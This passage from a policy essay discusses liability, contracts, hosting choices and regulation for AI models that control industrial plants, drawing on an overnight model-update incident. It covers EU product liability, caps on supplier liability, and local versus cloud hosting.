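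Liability depends on who suffers the loss. Injured workers and neighbours would normally claim against the plant first, since an employer can't transfer its safety duties to a supplier. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was negligent. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that its update introduced. The directive does not cover the plant's lost production or damage to property used only for business.

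The plant depends on its contract to recover those losses. Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Under a cap of one year's fees, a hypothetical plant that pays €200,000 a year and loses €20 million could recover at most 1% of its loss. A higher cap would help, but a supplier that earns €200,000 a year from the plant has little reason to accept liability for a loss a hundred times as large.

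It is therefore better for the contract to prevent unexpected model changes. It can name an exact model version, forbid changes without the plant's written consent, and require the supplier to keep the old version available while the plant tests the new one. For a review like Yokkaichi's, that overlap would have to last six months. Urgent security fixes need a separate clause, because refusing every change would leave known flaws in place. The plant could agree to switch to its fallback while it tests such a fix, provided its staff can run the process that way for long enough.

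### Local or cloud hosting

The overnight update could not have happened if the model had run on the plant's own computer. Local hosting also shortens delays and keeps process data on site. CISA recommends that each part of an OT network rely as little as possible on outside networks for its critical functions. The December 2025 guidance adds a political reason for local hosting, since a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government even against the customer's interests. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that this can happen quickly.

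Cloud hosting also has advantages. A large provider has security staff on duty around the clock and can replace a dangerous model for every customer within hours, while a local copy keeps its flaws until somebody at the plant replaces it. A plant that neglects its passwords, as the Polish wind farms did, will probably neglect its model server too. Some models are too large for the computers a plant can afford, and some developers do not offer their models for local use.

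Whether a model should run in the cloud or on site depends mainly on what it controls. A model that suggests maintenance dates can run in the cloud, since losing it for a day does little harm. A model that sets valves or cooling should run on site, with the cloud used only for training, unless the plant has a local fallback that it has tested for longer than the worst likely outage. A plant that can't maintain its own server should probably not give an AI that kind of control yet.

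### Binding rules or voluntary guidance

The strongest argument for binding rules is that the people at risk often don't sign the contract. Neighbours of a chemical plant can't negotiate the notice period for its AI model. Small operators have little bargaining power either, since no large cloud provider will rewrite its terms for one water utility. A law changes the terms for every customer. Advice alone has also left basic weaknesses in place. Security agencies had warned against default passwords for years before attackers used them in Poland and Pennsylvania.

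Those who prefer guidance can point to the EU, which had to postpone the AI Act's duties for infrastructure because the standards were not ready. Those duties now begin two years after the agencies published their guidance in December 2025. A detailed rule may also lock in today's methods or encourage companies to describe a risky system in a way that keeps it out of scope. The AI Act leaves some room for this because the provider states the system's purpose. Guidance can also gain legal weight without a new law, for example when parties write it into a contract or a court uses it to decide what a careful operator would have done.

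The overnight case supports binding rules for three duties that do not depend on the technology: giving notice before a model changes, reviewing the change before it reaches the process, and keeping a safety function that the model can't alter. Plants with large chemical hazards already have to do most of the review and keep most of the separate safety function. Notice has to come from suppliers, and for most hosted models it still depends on what the customer can negotiate. Methods for testing a learned controller are changing too fast to be set in law, so they are better covered by guidance.
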